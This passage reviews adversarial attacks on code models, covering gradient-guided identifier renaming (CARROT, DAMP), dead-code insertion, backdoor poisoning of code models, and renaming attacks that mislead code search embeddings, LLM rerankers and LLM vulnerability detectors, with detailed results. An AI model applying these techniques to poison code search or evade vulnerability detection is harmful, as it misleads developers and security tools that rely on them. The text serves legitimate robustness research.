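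The attacker has to balance realistic inputs against useful gradients, because at a low temperature the blend barely responds to changes in $p$. The derivative of the winning share with respect to its own logarithm is $\tilde{u}(1 - \tilde{u})/T$, which is 0.23 at $T = 1$ but only 0.002 at $T = 0.1$.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2019), which uses Gumbel-softmax to attack models with discrete inputs, points out another advantage. The attack can adjust unconstrained numbers and turn them into probabilities with softmax. The entries are then always positive and sum to 1, so the attack doesn't need the projection step.

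Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Code Watermarking with Dual-Channel Transformations*, used the method to hide an identifying code in functions by choosing variable names and programming style. This poses a similar problem to an attack. They gave keywords, operators and other invalid names a probability of 0, which easily enforces a rule that Srikant and colleagues' formula leaves out. At each training step, they also blocked a random half of the variable names, because the system might otherwise have settled on one fixed name for each hidden message. More than 97% of the marked programs passed all their tests.

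Yang and colleagues also used gradients for structural changes, such as turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. They trained a small network to predict how each combination of changes would alter the model's internal summary of a function. The real edits still happen outside the model, but gradients can pass through the prediction. This partly answers Bielik and Vechev's objection, although it works only for a fixed set of changes and depends on how accurate the prediction is.

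Chang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation*, poison training data by using Gumbel-softmax to choose new names for all of a program's identifiers together. They argue that greedy methods, which optimise one identifier at a time, often get stuck because they ignore how the names interact. Since their method may rename every identifier, it doesn't have to pick which ones to change.

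### Site selection after 2021

Even some of the researchers who introduced site selection did not use it in later work. *CLAWSAT* (Jia, Srikant and colleagues, 2022), a paper on training more robust code models, still measures an attack's strength by its number of sites, but it picks the sites at random and uses the gradient only to choose what to put there. The paper doesn't explain the change. Its method generates attacks repeatedly during training, so avoiding the extra computation may have mattered more than a few points of attack success.

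Their results also show that attacking more random sites quickly yields diminishing returns. One of their comparison models, ContraCode, had an F1 score of 36.28 on Python code summarisation. Attacking one random site reduced it to 28.97 and attacking five reduced it to 25.14, so the first site lowered the score almost twice as much as the next four combined.

The black-box attack in *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* chooses sites and names together without relaxation. It gives each identifier a small pool of similarly spelled names taken from other code. At each step, it tests candidate renamings on the target model and applies the one that lowers the attack score most. Every test uses a real program, so the attack never has to convert fractions back into names. But with five variables and 20 candidates each, trying every option takes 100 model runs per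 step.

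## Gradient-guided hill climbing on recurrent, tree-based and CodeBERT classifiers

An attacker can use the gradient to propose new names and ordinary model runs to decide which ones to keep, so every program tested is a real one. *Towards Robustness of Deep Program Processing Models* (2022) introduced one such attack, CARROT. Like DAMP, it tests a shortlist of names chosen with the gradient, but it can rename several identifiers in turn and keeps a new name only if the model becomes less confident in the correct answer. Its developers tested it on seven classifiers, including CodeBERT, so the results bear on whether gradients also help against pretrained transformers.

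### How the search works

CARROT is a form of hill climbing, a search that moves to a neighbouring option only when that option is better. Its aim is to lower $p$, the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Each round has four steps:

1. Take one identifier in the program and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to its embedding.
2. Score the possible new names, and make *n* copies of the program, each using a different one of the *n* best names.
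3. Run the model on all the copies, and stop if it gets one wrong.
4. Otherwise, find the copy with the lowest $p$. If its $p$ is lower than the current program's, continue from that copy. If not, keep the current program.

The attack can rename variables, functions and user-defined types such as C structs, but not names that files outside the attacker's control might depend on. New names must be legal identifiers from the model's vocabulary that the program doesn't already use.

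The method section gives no rule for choosing which identifier to rename in each round. The choice matters most after a failed round, because the program and its gradient haven't changed, so renaming the same identifier would produce the same shortlist and fail again. If no identifier's shortlist contains an improvement, the search is stuck. DAMP avoids this by continuing from every name on its shortlist, including those that made the result worse.

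### Scoring names by direction alone

CARROT doesn't use the plain first-order score. It divides the score by the distance between the two embeddings:

$$S(t, s) = \frac{(e_t - e_s) \cdot g}{\|e_t - e_s\|}$$

Here $e_s$ is the embedding of the current name, $e_t$ is the embedding of the candidate, and $g$ is the gradient. The score equals $\|g\| \cos\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the gradient and the move from the old name to the new one, so it doesn't depend on the length of that move. CARROT's developers picture the shortlist as the names inside a thin cone around the gradient. *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* (2024) presents this score as its example of a gradient attack on embeddings and contrasts it with attacks that make the whole problem continuous.

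Dividing by distance corrects the ranking in the earlier worked example. The plain score put `ttypes` (2.2) far ahead of `items` (0.54), although `items` raises the loss more. `ttypes` is more than four times as far from `array` as `items` is, so the new scores are 0.78 for `ttypes` and 0.85 for `items`.

The division can also cause the opposite mistake. A name only 0.01 away from `array`, exactly in the direction of the gradient, would score slightly higher than `items` but raise the loss by less than 0.01. Testing the shortlist limits the damage, unless the list is full of such names. CARROT's developers didn't compare their score with the plain one, so it is unclear which works better in practice.

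### Dead code without gradients

A second version of CARROT inserts and deletes dead code, such as an empty statement, `if(false);` or `while(false);`. It runs the same hill climbing but generates its candidates at random. In each candidate it inserts a statement with probability

$$r = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{ins}}}{n_{\text{max}}}$$

and otherwise deletes one that it inserted earlier. Here $n_{\text{ins}}$ is the number of inserted statements currently in the program and $n_{\text{max}}$ is the maximum allowed, so insertions become rarer as the dead code builds up.

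CARROT's developers give two reasons for not using gradients here. Most code models produce no gradient for a whole statement, although one could average the gradients of its tokens. Inserting a statement also has no derivative. Ramakrishnan and colleagues' sketches only partly avoid this obstacle, and CARROT's dead statements contain no names to choose with a gradient.

### Three tasks and seven models

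The first task is functionality classification, where the model identifies which of 104 programming problems a program solves. The second is clone detection, where the model decides whether two programs do the same thing. The third is defect prediction, where the model predicts whether a program is correct, gives a wrong answer, runs out of time or crashes. The programs for defect prediction came from CodeChef, a programming competition site, and the labels came from the site's test results.

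The GRU and LSTM are recurrent networks, and the CARROT experiments used versions that read the tokens in both directions. ASTNN, TBCNN and CDLH work on the syntax tree. LSCNN processes each statement separately, then reads the sequence of statements with an LSTM. CodeBERT is the only transformer.

The developers measured the relative fall in accuracy for functionality classification and in F1 for the other two tasks. They attacked only programs that the model had classified correctly, so for functionality classification the relative fall in accuracy equals the attack success rate. They used a random fifth of each test set and repeated every attack five times.

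Their random baseline makes one random change per round and keeps it if $p$ falls. The table gives the average relative fall in performance for two versions of the baseline, one that renames identifiers and one that inserts or deletes dead code.

| Model | Tasks | Random renaming (%) | Random dead code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | All three | 66.1 | 40.7 |
| LSTM | All three | 60.0 | 34.0 |
| ASTNN | All three | 45.7 | 29.9 |
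| LSCNN | All three | 51.9 | 45.1 |
| TBCNN | All three | 65.2 | 12.5 |
| CodeBERT | Functionality, defects | 61.6 | 25.1 |
| CDLH | Clones | 64.4 | 27.4 |

Random renaming cut the performance of all seven models by more than 40%, in each case more than random dead code did. CodeBERT has no result for clone detection because it failed at the task before any attack. Only about one pair in fifteen was a clone, and CodeBERT labelled almost every pair as different, which gave it an accuracy of about 93% but an F1 score of zero.

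Using the syntax tree did not consistently protect models against renaming. Random renaming reduced ASTNN's performance the least, but it reduced the performance of TBCNN and CDLH, which also use the tree, about as much as the GRU's.

### How much better CARROT did than MHM

The main comparison is with MHM (the Metropolis–Hastings Modifier), an earlier attack that does not use gradients. MHM renames a randomly chosen identifier to a randomly chosen name and accepts the change with probability $\min\left(1, \frac{1 - p'}{1 - p}\right)$, where $p$ and $p'$ are the probabilities of the correct label before and after the change. It therefore sometimes keeps a renaming that raises the probability of the correct label.

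CARROT's renaming attack reduced performance by 87.2% on average, compared with 75.5% for MHM. CARROT's average reduction was 93.2% for the GRU, LSTM and ASTNN, and 77.4% for the other four models. Each group covers nine model-task pairs, so weighting the pairs equally gives an overall average of about 85%, slightly below the published 87.2%.

CARROT also found successful attacks more efficiently than MHM, averaging 192 model calls and 2.4 seconds, compared with 457 calls and 5.8 seconds. These averages cover only the GRU, LSTM and ASTNN, and CARROT's include its dead-code version. Renaming alone took 174 calls and 2.6 seconds, and dead code took 210 calls and 2.1 seconds. The dead-code version uses no gradients, yet it needed less than half as many calls as MHM. Some of CARROT's advantage in renaming may likewise come from hill climbing, but the two versions make edits too different for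 this comparison to confirm it.

The saving also varied widely. CARROT's renaming attack needed 123 calls on average against ASTNN on functionality classification, about a tenth as many as MHM. It took 10.4 seconds per success against the same model on clone detection, four times its overall average.

In clone detection, MHM reduced the performance of both ASTNN and TBCNN much more than CARROT did. CARROT's developers found in their logs that the renaming attack often got stuck where no single change helped, even though it used gradients to shortlist changes. MHM can escape because it sometimes accepts a change for the worse. CARROT's developers also suggest that random search may simply work better for clone detection.

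Human readers found the gradient-guided renamings slightly less conspicuous than those made by MHM or at random. Nine computer science students with at least three years of experience in C or C++ volunteered to count the unusual parts of short programs, with 20 to 40 seconds for each. They found an average of 0.84 per program after CARROT's renaming, 0.97 after MHM's and 1.02 after random renaming. A reader might, for example, find the name `worker` odd in a program that reverses sentences. CARROT's developers think it did better because it needed fewer changes, but the students still counted about twice as many unusual parts in its programs as in the originals.

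### What the search budgets do to the comparison

CARROT's renaming attack and MHM could test more programs than random renaming. Against the GRU, LSTM and ASTNN, CARROT and MHM could each test 2,000 programs (40 candidates in each of 50 rounds), while random renaming could test 100. Against the other four models, the limits were 200 for CARROT and MHM and 40 for random renaming.

This makes random renaming a poor baseline for measuring how much the gradient helps. Random renaming reduced the performance of the first three models by about 57% on average, 36 points less than CARROT, but it had only a twentieth as many tries. On the other four models, it had a fifth as many tries and reduced performance by about 60% on average, about 17 points less than CARROT. The gap might be smaller because the numbers of tries were closer or because the models were different.

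MHM is a better comparison on the first three models because its budget matches CARROT's, but the two attacks still differ in how they propose names and how they decide which to keep. A cleaner test would run CARROT's hill climbing with 40 random names per round instead of 40 chosen with the gradient. CARROT's developers didn't report that experiment. In a 2025 review of 45 papers on testing code models, Asgari and colleagues listed a comparison of gradient-based, sampling and evolutionary methods on shared benchmarks as future work. Wen, Hu and colleagues compared seven search algorithms on pretrained models in *Variable Renaming-Based Adversarial Test Generation for Code Model* (2025), but for black-box attacks.

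### What happened to CodeBERT

CARROT's renaming attack cut CodeBERT's F1 score on defect prediction by more than 90%, from 76.2 to below 7.6. When the attack also inserted dead code, fewer than 6% of the model's predictions survived. Pretraining on a large collection of code evidently didn't stop the model from relying on names.

CodeBERT was more robust overall than LSCNN and TBCNN under the same search budgets. CARROT's developers attribute this to CodeBERT's larger number of parameters and its pretraining, but they tested neither explanation. Yefet and colleagues had suggested that more parameters had the opposite effect in code2vec.

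In CARROT's results, gradient-guided renaming did more damage to CodeBERT, the only transformer included, than random renaming did. This contradicts *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns* (Nguyen, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), which describes random renaming as the version of CARROT that performs best against transformers. CARROT's developers report a baseline beating their attack only in clone detection, where they didn't attack CodeBERT.

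The mistake may have come from the choice of baseline. Nguyen and colleagues were studying black-box attacks, so they needed a version that doesn't use gradients. Of the two random baselines, renaming did better on CodeBERT, with a fall of 61.6% compared with 25.1% for dead code. They also describe a version of CARROT that uses the gradient to insert dead code, but no such version exists.

However, the results for CodeBERT don't show how much the gradient contributes, since CARROT had five times as many tries as random renaming. MHM had as many tries as CARROT, but they were split into 20 rounds of only 10 names each. CARROT's developers suspect that having so few candidates made MHM purely random. In their robustness estimates for functionality classification and defect prediction, MHM generally did worse than the random baselines, although those baselines could also insert dead code while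 MHM could only rename.

### Later tests on pretrained transformers

Nguyen and colleagues used random renaming as their baseline, so their experiments show what it can do to transformers when it has a larger budget. They allowed up to 2,000 steps and 100 seconds per program and attacked CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, a related model that also receives the data flow between variables. The table gives the attack success rate of random renaming.

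| Task | CodeBERT (%) | GraphCodeBERT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Identify a program's author | 48.5 | 59.8 |
| Detect vulnerabilities | 62.0 | 74.6 |
| Detect clones | 10.8 | 10.2 |

The success rates are highest for vulnerability detection, where both models answered a yes-or-no question correctly only about 64% of the time. Many of their correct answers were probably close calls that any change to the code could flip. Random renaming rarely worked in clone detection, where accuracy was about 97%. A better method of choosing names has the most room to improve results on that task, but Nguyen and colleagues didn't try the gradient there. Their own attack, which inserts dead code built from patterns that influence the model, had a success rate 30% higher on average than "CARROT". The "CARROT" in that comparison renamed at random, so the result doesn't show that their attack beats the gradient-guided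 version.

Tian, Chen and Jin (2023), in *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models*, compared their attack, CODA, with gradient-guided CARROT. They fine-tuned CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 on five classification tasks each and attacked the resulting 15 models. CODA doesn't use gradients. It takes the model's second most likely label for the target program and finds training programs with that label that the model classifies correctly. It then makes the target program more like them, first by changing its structure and then by renaming its identifiers.

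In one example, CodeBERT correctly classified a sorting function with 96.52% confidence, and CARROT failed to find an attack. CODA used a function that checks for palindromes as a reference. It changed the sorting function's `for` loops to `while` loops and renamed `a` and `n` to `t` and `len`, names that occur in the palindrome function. CodeBERT then predicted "palindrome" with 90.88% confidence.

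On average across the 15 models, CODA found 88.05% more successful attacks than CARROT, and it finished all of them in 197 hours, while CARROT took 291. So gradient guidance is not the only way to attack a transformer efficiently. But CODA changes the program's structure in ways that CARROT can't, so the result doesn't show that it chooses better names. CODA also needs the model's training data, as does the TFIDF baseline for code2vec.

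There is still little evidence about gradient-guided attacks on CodeBERT and similar models, partly because much of the work on these models has used black-box attacks. Chen and colleagues describe CodeBERT-attack, which repeatedly replaces identifiers, and RADAR-Attack, which changes function names and reduces the performance of models such as CodeT5. Most of the white-box attacks they list target older designs such as code2vec, graph networks and LSTMs, although one targets GPT-2 as a code generator.

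*Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (2022), which introduced the black-box attack ALERT, rules out the gradient-based attack DAMP for CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT because these models split names into smaller pieces, while DAMP needs one-hot vectors. This is a problem for an attack that treats a whole name as one entry in a table, but an attacker can score the pieces instead, much as DAMP did with single characters in graph networks.

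CARROT's formula gives each name a single embedding, $e_s$ or $e_t$, but CodeBERT may split a name such as `upperhexdigits` into several pieces, each with its own embedding and gradient. CARROT's developers don't explain how they combined these embeddings and gradients, or whether they considered only single-piece names.

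## Names split into sub-tokens in code search models

Wang and colleagues' attack on code search scores the sub-tokens of a name separately and joins the best replacements into a new name. It also rewards sub-tokens that resemble words in the query. On a model other than the one used to compute the attack, this reward contributes more than the gradient does.

### How names become sub-tokens

Modern models usually divide text into sub-tokens, pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Big Code != Big Vocabulary* (2020) describes byte-pair encoding, a common way to build such a vocabulary for source code. The method starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs most often in the training data. Common words such as `exception` therefore become single sub-tokens, while rare names stay split into several.

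Tokenizers split names based on statistics, so they often cut them in odd places. Li, Deng and Nie (2025) show in *TokDrift* that Llama-3 splits `sortedLst` into `sorted`, `L` and `st`, but `sorted_lst` into `sorted` and `_lst`. They tested nine language models on fixing, summarising and translating code. Changing only the naming style changed whether the answer was correct in 9.26% of the affected cases on average. For DeepSeek-Coder 33B, the rate was 10.82% when the new style changed how at least one name was split and 6.61% when it didn't.

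### Scoring and joining the pieces

Wang and colleagues call the score for one piece its influence. It is the same first-order score as before, but it uses the piece's embedding instead of the whole name's and sums the gradient over the places where the piece occurs in that identifier. For `sortedLst`, the attack computes one score per candidate for each of the three pieces.

Wang and colleagues usually compute the attack on CodeT5+, a small model for which filtering leaves about 15,100 candidates per piece. Scoring the candidates for three pieces separately takes about 45,000 scores, although they could form more than three trillion names.

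When an attack joins its chosen sub-tokens into a name, the model splits that name again and may get different sub-tokens. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an attack that chooses "jui" and "cy", but the tokenizer splits "juicy" into "juic" and "y". About 2% of their tokens changed this way, and the attacks still worked. Their attack favoured fluent English, however, so names built from unrelated sub-tokens may change more often.

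The number of sub-tokens in a name can also change, which shifts everything after the name. The attack only swaps one sub-token for another, so it can't deliberately turn a name with one sub-token into a name with three.

Some tokenizers also attach neighbouring characters to a name. In OASIS, another code search model, the variable `query` becomes the token `(query` in one place and `query` with a leading space in another. To rename it to `number`, both `(number` and `number` with a leading space must be in the vocabulary. To check a replacement, Wang and colleagues remove the part the two tokens share, which is `query` before the renaming and `number` after it, and require the remaining characters to stay the same.

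To keep the new names distinct, the attack uses the Hungarian algorithm, which assigns a different replacement to each piece to maximize the total score. Suppose `tab` scores 5 with `load` and 4 with `data`, while `hdus` scores 4 with `load` and 1 with `data`. Replacing `tab` with `load`, its highest-scoring option, gives a total of 6, so the algorithm instead replaces `tab` with `data` and `hdus` with `load`, for a total of 8. Different pieces can still form the same name, since `to` + `data` and `toda` + `ta` both spell `todata`, so an implementation also has to compare the complete names.

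### Keeping the names readable

Choosing replacements by gradient score alone often produces long, meaningless names. In one example, variants of the attack renamed variables to `getToElasticsearchgpu` and `wrapsosh`. Wang and colleagues therefore require each replacement to have at least as many underscores or capital letters as the original sub-token. For instance, a replacement for the `L` in `sortedLst` would need a capital letter. The attack does not replace sub-tokens that only separate words, such as a lone underscore.

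This filter preserves naming style but doesn't check whether a name suits the code. It reduces the attack's average gain in similarity by only 0.62 points on CodeT5+ and 0.70 points on Nomic-embed-code, a model about 60 times as large.

### A reward for resembling the query

The final score for replacing a piece $t$ with $t'$ is its influence plus a reward for resembling any piece $q$ of the query $Q$:

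$$\text{influence}(t, t') + \alpha \max_{q \in Q} \, (e_q \cdot e_{t'})$$

The weight $\alpha$ is 0.1, but the query's share of the score also depends on the relative size of the two terms, which can differ greatly. Suppose `frame` has an influence of 0.05 and a dot product of 0.2 with the closest query piece, while `load` has an influence of 0.03 and a dot product of 1. The totals are 0.07 and 0.13, so `load` scores higher despite its lower influence.

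In a test on 1,000 pairs, raising $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.1 increased the gain from 33.95 to 39.83 points on CodeT5+ and from 28.78 to 42.39 on Nomic. Raising it to 0.5 slightly reduced both gains.

Running the attack for ten rounds instead of five would double the computation and add less than 0.02 to the similarity. Making 10,000 attacked snippets on CodeT5+ took eight hours on one graphics card, or about three seconds each.

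In one of the paper's examples, the C++ function `fp_reverse` reverses a string in place, while the query describes a function that copies a string. The attack renamed `s` to `reference`, `len` to `content`, `ix` to `assignment` and `t` to `output`, all words from the query. Similarity rose from 0.39 to 0.65 on CodeT5+ and from 0.10 to 0.51 on Nomic.

The attack can also rename the function itself. For the query "fastest way to load data", it changed `write_fits`, a method that writes a table to a file, to `load_fast`. Search models probably give a lot of weight to a function's name, but code that calls `write_fits` would break unless the attacker updated those calls too.

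### How far similarity rises

Wang and colleagues attacked 10,000 pairs of queries and snippets from CosQA, a set of web queries about Python. The attack raised similarity on CodeT5+ by an average of 38.86 points, on a scale where 100 is the maximum, and similarity rose for 9,899 of the pairs. Without further changes, the renamed snippets also raised similarity on three models that the attack had not used, including the closed model Voyage-code-3.

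A rise in similarity matters only if it lifts the irrelevant snippet above the correct one. The table adds the average rise to the average similarity of irrelevant snippets. It also covers CLARC (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of C and C++ functions built from GitHub projects.

| Data and model | Irrelevant snippet | Average rise | Irrelevant snippet after attack | Correct snippet |
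|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosQA, CodeT5+ | 20.6 | 38.9 | 59.5 | 54.2 |
| CosQA, OASIS | 47.1 | 18.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 |
| CosQA, Nomic | 2.0 | 39.3 | 41.2 | 41.8 |
| CosQA, Voyage | 37.8 | 27.1 | 65.0 | 71.4 |
| CLARC, CodeT5+ | 25.8 | 26.6 | 52.4 | 52.9 |
| CLARC, OASIS | 54.6 | 13.1 | 67.7 | 85.8 |
| CLARC, Nomic | 7.4 | 24.7 | 32.1 | 55.7 |
| CLARC, Voyage | 40.1 | 14.0 | 54.0 | 73.9 |

On CosQA, the average attacked snippet outranks the average correct one only with CodeT5+. It comes close with the other three models, so an attacker with many snippets can expect some to outrank correct ones. On CLARC, the gap between the two stays wide for every model except CodeT5+.

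### How far the correct answer falls

The usual measure of search quality is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR). A query scores 1 if the correct snippet comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The MRR is the average of these scores over all queries, here multiplied by 100.

In the main search test, every CosQA query had its own pool of 500 snippets. The attack replaced 10% of the irrelevant ones, about 50, with versions aimed at that query. MRR fell from 74.08 to 1.79 on CodeT5+ and from 87.06 to 9.52 on Voyage. Fifty snippets can push a correct answer from first place only to 51st, which would still score 1.96. The lower score of 1.79 suggests that the calculation counts low ranks as zero.

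Smaller numbers of attacked snippets also did a lot of damage:

| Attacked snippets per query | MRR, CodeT5+ | MRR, Voyage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.08 | 87.06 |
| 5 | 20.54 | 43.15 |
| 10 | 9.09 | 29.98 |
| 25 | 2.80 | 15.72 |
| 50 | 1.79 | 9.52 |

With five attacked snippets, the correct answer was still among Voyage's top ten results almost as often as before the attack. A programmer who reads all ten could still find it, but a tool that takes only the top result would usually get the wrong code.

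These tests favour the attacker, who gets a fresh set of snippets for every query. Wang and colleagues also ran a harder test in which 20 queries shared one corpus of 500 snippets. They attacked 50 snippets for each query but added only the best one to the corpus. They then tried to make each snippet target two or four queries at once. The table gives the MRR.

| Attacked snippets in the corpus | CodeT5+ | OASIS | Nomic |
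|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0 | 78.9 | 81.2 |
| 20, one query each | 40.8 | 67.0 | 66.8 |
| 10, two queries each | 69.8 | 73.9 | 76.2 |
| 5, four queries each | 74.7 | 74.5 | 75.4 |

One attacked snippet can lower the correct answer by at most one place, which halves the score of a query whose answer came first. The fall to 40.8 on CodeT5+ is therefore close to the largest possible. On OASIS and Nomic the fall was roughly a third of that, so the attacked snippet probably ranked above the correct one for about a third of the queries. With 20 queries, moving one answer from first to second place changes the MRR by 2.5 points, so the small differences between the last two rows mean little.

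On CLARC, the 10% attack reduced CodeT5+'s MRR from 58.84 to 2.16, but Voyage's only from 86.92 to 61.26. The benchmark also includes a test without an attacker, in which Wang and colleagues gave random names to all the identifiers in the same group of functions. Voyage's MRR fell only to 80.68 in that test, so it can find most of these functions without useful names. Its MRR fell more when a tenth of the snippets had misleading names than when all of them had meaningless ones.

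### What the gradient contributes

Wang and colleagues removed the gradient and the query reward in turn and repeated the test on 10,000 CosQA pairs. The table gives the average rise in similarity.

| Attack | CodeT5+ | Nomic |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 38.86 | 39.25 |
| Without the gradient | 30.91 | 35.35 |
| Without the query reward | 30.93 | 22.68 |

Without the gradient, the attack mostly copies words from the query into the code. This version achieves 80% of the full attack's rise on CodeT5+ and 90% on Nomic. The gradient, which is computed from CodeT5+, adds 7.95 points on that model but only 3.90 on Nomic.

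On CodeT5+, the gradient alone does as well as copying, so either method can largely replace the other. They also often agree, since in 83% of cases the full attack's choice was among the 20 candidates with the highest influence. But on Nomic, the gradient alone achieves only 58% of the full rise. Copying query words therefore accounts for most of the attack's effect when it transfers.

The gradient's remaining advantage may be that it helps the attacker choose where to put each word. The query reward for `load` is the same whether it replaces part of the function's name or a variable that occurs once. The gradient differs between these positions, so the attacker can use it to put the most useful words where they have the most effect.

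### Why different tokenizers don't stop the attack

CodeT5+ has a vocabulary of about 32,000 sub-tokens, while OASIS, Nomic and Voyage each have about 152,000. CodeT5+ will therefore often split the new names differently from the other three, yet the attack still works. Sharing a tokenizer doesn't seem to help the attack much. OASIS and Voyage use the same one, but snippets made on OASIS raised similarity on Voyage by 19.04 points, compared with 27.13 for snippets made on CodeT5+.

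Names that copy query words may work against many code search models because a word like `data` has much the same meaning in any of them, however the model splits it. Names chosen by gradient alone may depend more on one model's embeddings. Consistent with this, Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) found in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* that HotFlip performed poorly against text search models whose gradients the attacker lacked.

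Copying should work less well if the victim words the query differently. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini write three paraphrases of each query and tested the old snippets against them. The rise on CodeT5+ fell from 38.86 to 33.33 on CosQA and from 26.60 to 10.58 on CLARC. They conclude that the attack targets the intent behind a query, not its exact words, but the larger drop on CLARC shows that the wording still matters. Even on CosQA, more than half of the pieces in the paraphrases came from the original queries.

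### Comparisons with DAMP and CodeAttack

Wang and colleagues compared their attack with two earlier ones on 1,000 CosQA pairs. One of these, DAMP, computed directly on OASIS, raised similarity by 10.45 points in 81 minutes. Their attack, computed on CodeT5+ and transferred to OASIS, raised it by 18.66 points in 47 minutes.

The new attack's lead over DAMP doesn't show that it uses the gradient better. DAMP was built for classification and had to be adapted to search. In its published form it renames a single variable, while the new attack can rename every identifier and copies words from the query. The surrogate also matters. In the main test, the new attack raised similarity on OASIS by only 13.68 points when it was computed on OASIS itself, so a large part of its lead seems to come from using CodeT5+ as the surrogate.

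The other comparison was with CodeAttack, a black-box attack by Jha and Reddy (2022). It hides one token at a time to find those that most affect the model's output, then uses CodeBERT to suggest replacements that fit the surrounding code. On Voyage, CodeAttack raised similarity by 5.18 points with 10.8 million calls to the model, while the transferred attack raised it by 28.03 points with 1,000 calls, one for each finished snippet.

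Jha and Reddy designed CodeAttack to attack models that translate, repair and summarise code, although Wang and colleagues describe it, too, as a classification attack they adapted. Jha and Reddy also limited it to small changes that keep the code looking natural. The adapted version used about 10,800 calls per snippet, while the original averaged 37 against CodeT5 on translation. CodeAttack also has no mechanism for favouring words from a search query. Copying query words without a gradient would be a much stronger baseline, and on Nomic it was nearly as good as the full attack.

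### Language models as search tools

Embedding models are often only one stage of a search tool. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) describes production systems that first retrieve a list of snippets and then rerank it with another model, which could move attacked snippets back down. It also tests newer embedding models, such as Qwen3-Embedding and Gemini Embedding 2, on which the attack has not yet been tried.

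Wang and colleagues also tested two large language models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Pro, which gives some idea of how the attack affects more capable models. Each model received a detailed description and a set of functions, and had to pick the function that matched. The researchers replaced two of the wrong functions with versions modified to attack CodeT5+. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five programming languages.

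| Attack | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6 | 95.0 |
| Full attack | 77.0 | 78.0 |
| Without the gradient | 83.8 | 84.0 |
| Without the query reward | 88.4 | 86.6 |
| Without the style filter | 90.4 | 91.4 |

The attack raised both models' error rates by about 17 percentage points, even though their input included the code itself. Copying query words without the gradient caused more than 60% of this increase. The gradient added six to seven points, a larger share of the total effect than on Nomic. But the benchmark has only 200 queries, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

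The style filter had almost no effect on embedding models, but removing it here eliminated most of the attack's damage. Wang and colleagues suggest that incoherent names are less effective against language models. An attacker therefore has to choose names that both look plausible and score highly.

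## What access to the target's own weights adds

An attacker without the target's weights can use gradients only from a surrogate model. With the weights, the attacker can compute the target's own gradient and test any number of names on the target without paying for queries or being noticed. Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026), in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, measured the combined effect of these advantages on language models that classify C and C++ functions as vulnerable or harmless. Access to the weights raised the success rate of renaming by 9 to 81 percentage points, depending on the model, though the smallest of these gains may be noise.

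### Why names chosen on one model can work on another

A name can mislead two models if both have learned the same association, such as the one between `upperhexdigits` and `escape`. Models of code plausibly share such associations because they train on much of the same public code. Li and Tang (2025) give a similar explanation for attacks that insert code in *A Small Leak Sinks All*, where they say that models pretrained on large code collections learn the same general features. Wang and colleagues mention overlapping training data as a possible reason for transfer between search models, but consider the cause unclear.

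*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Code Comment Generation* (2021) found that renamed identifiers transferred well among five models that generate comments for code. The researchers chose names to mislead one model and then tried them on the other four. Performance fell by about 50% on Java and 37% on Python for every model except one, so DAMP's failure to transfer between graph networks is not a general rule.

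Even when a surrogate model partly agrees with the target, a name chosen on the surrogate loses much of its advantage on the target. Suppose an attacker has 15,000 candidate names, and the changes in loss each name causes on the two models are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$. The best name for the target raises the target's loss by about 4 standard deviations more than an average name does. The best name for the surrogate raises it by only about $4\rho$ standard deviations more, on average. With $\rho = 0.3$ that is 1.2 standard deviations, slightly less than the 1.5 expected from testing ten random names on the target and keeping the best.

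Some evidence suggests that models are sensitive to different positions in a program. Li and Tang masked different positions in 100 programs and measured how much each model's internal representation changed. For most pairs of models, the correlation between their results was below 0.1. Yet two kinds of inserted code, an `if` and a `while` that never run, worked against all three models they attacked. Their attack didn't rename anything, but if renaming behaves the same way, a surrogate would be more useful for choosing new names than for choosing which variables to rename.

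Li and Tang also argue that transfer depends on architecture, because the feature vectors of CodeT5 and CodeLlama were only 3.6 apart, while CodeBERT's were about 22 from both. This is weak evidence because the dimensions of one model's vectors don't correspond to those of another's, so the distance between them means little. CodeBERT would be about equally far from both if its vectors were just larger in magnitude.

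Chance also affects how well attacks transfer from a surrogate. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021), which isn't about code, compared two surrogates that differed only in the random weights used in training. Attacks computed on them had noticeably different success rates against 100 target models. A result from a single surrogate could therefore have been better or worse if the same model had been trained with different random weights.

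### Own gradients compared with a surrogate's

Sun and colleagues started from 5,000 vulnerable functions and attacked each model on the ones it correctly flagged. An attack succeeded if the model then called the function harmless. The surrogate was Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a smaller version of one of the targets. The table gives the success rate of renaming in percent. The last column gives the mean and spread over three runs, each using a different sample of functions to optimise the attack.

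| Target | Surrogate's gradients | Own gradients, main run | Own gradients, three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 26.94 | 92.60 | not repeated |
| CodeAstra | 4.72 | 85.41 | 80.7 ± 9.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.66 | 43.49 | 31.1 ± 11.3 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 1.31 | 16.27 | 17.6 ± 6.8 |

For Qwen and CodeAstra, the gains of 66 and 81 points are far larger than any spread between runs. Transfer tests alone can be very misleading, as the results for CodeAstra, a model fine-tuned to find vulnerabilities, show. 95% of its correct answers survived renaming with the surrogate's names, but fewer than 15% survived when the names were chosen using CodeAstra's own gradients.

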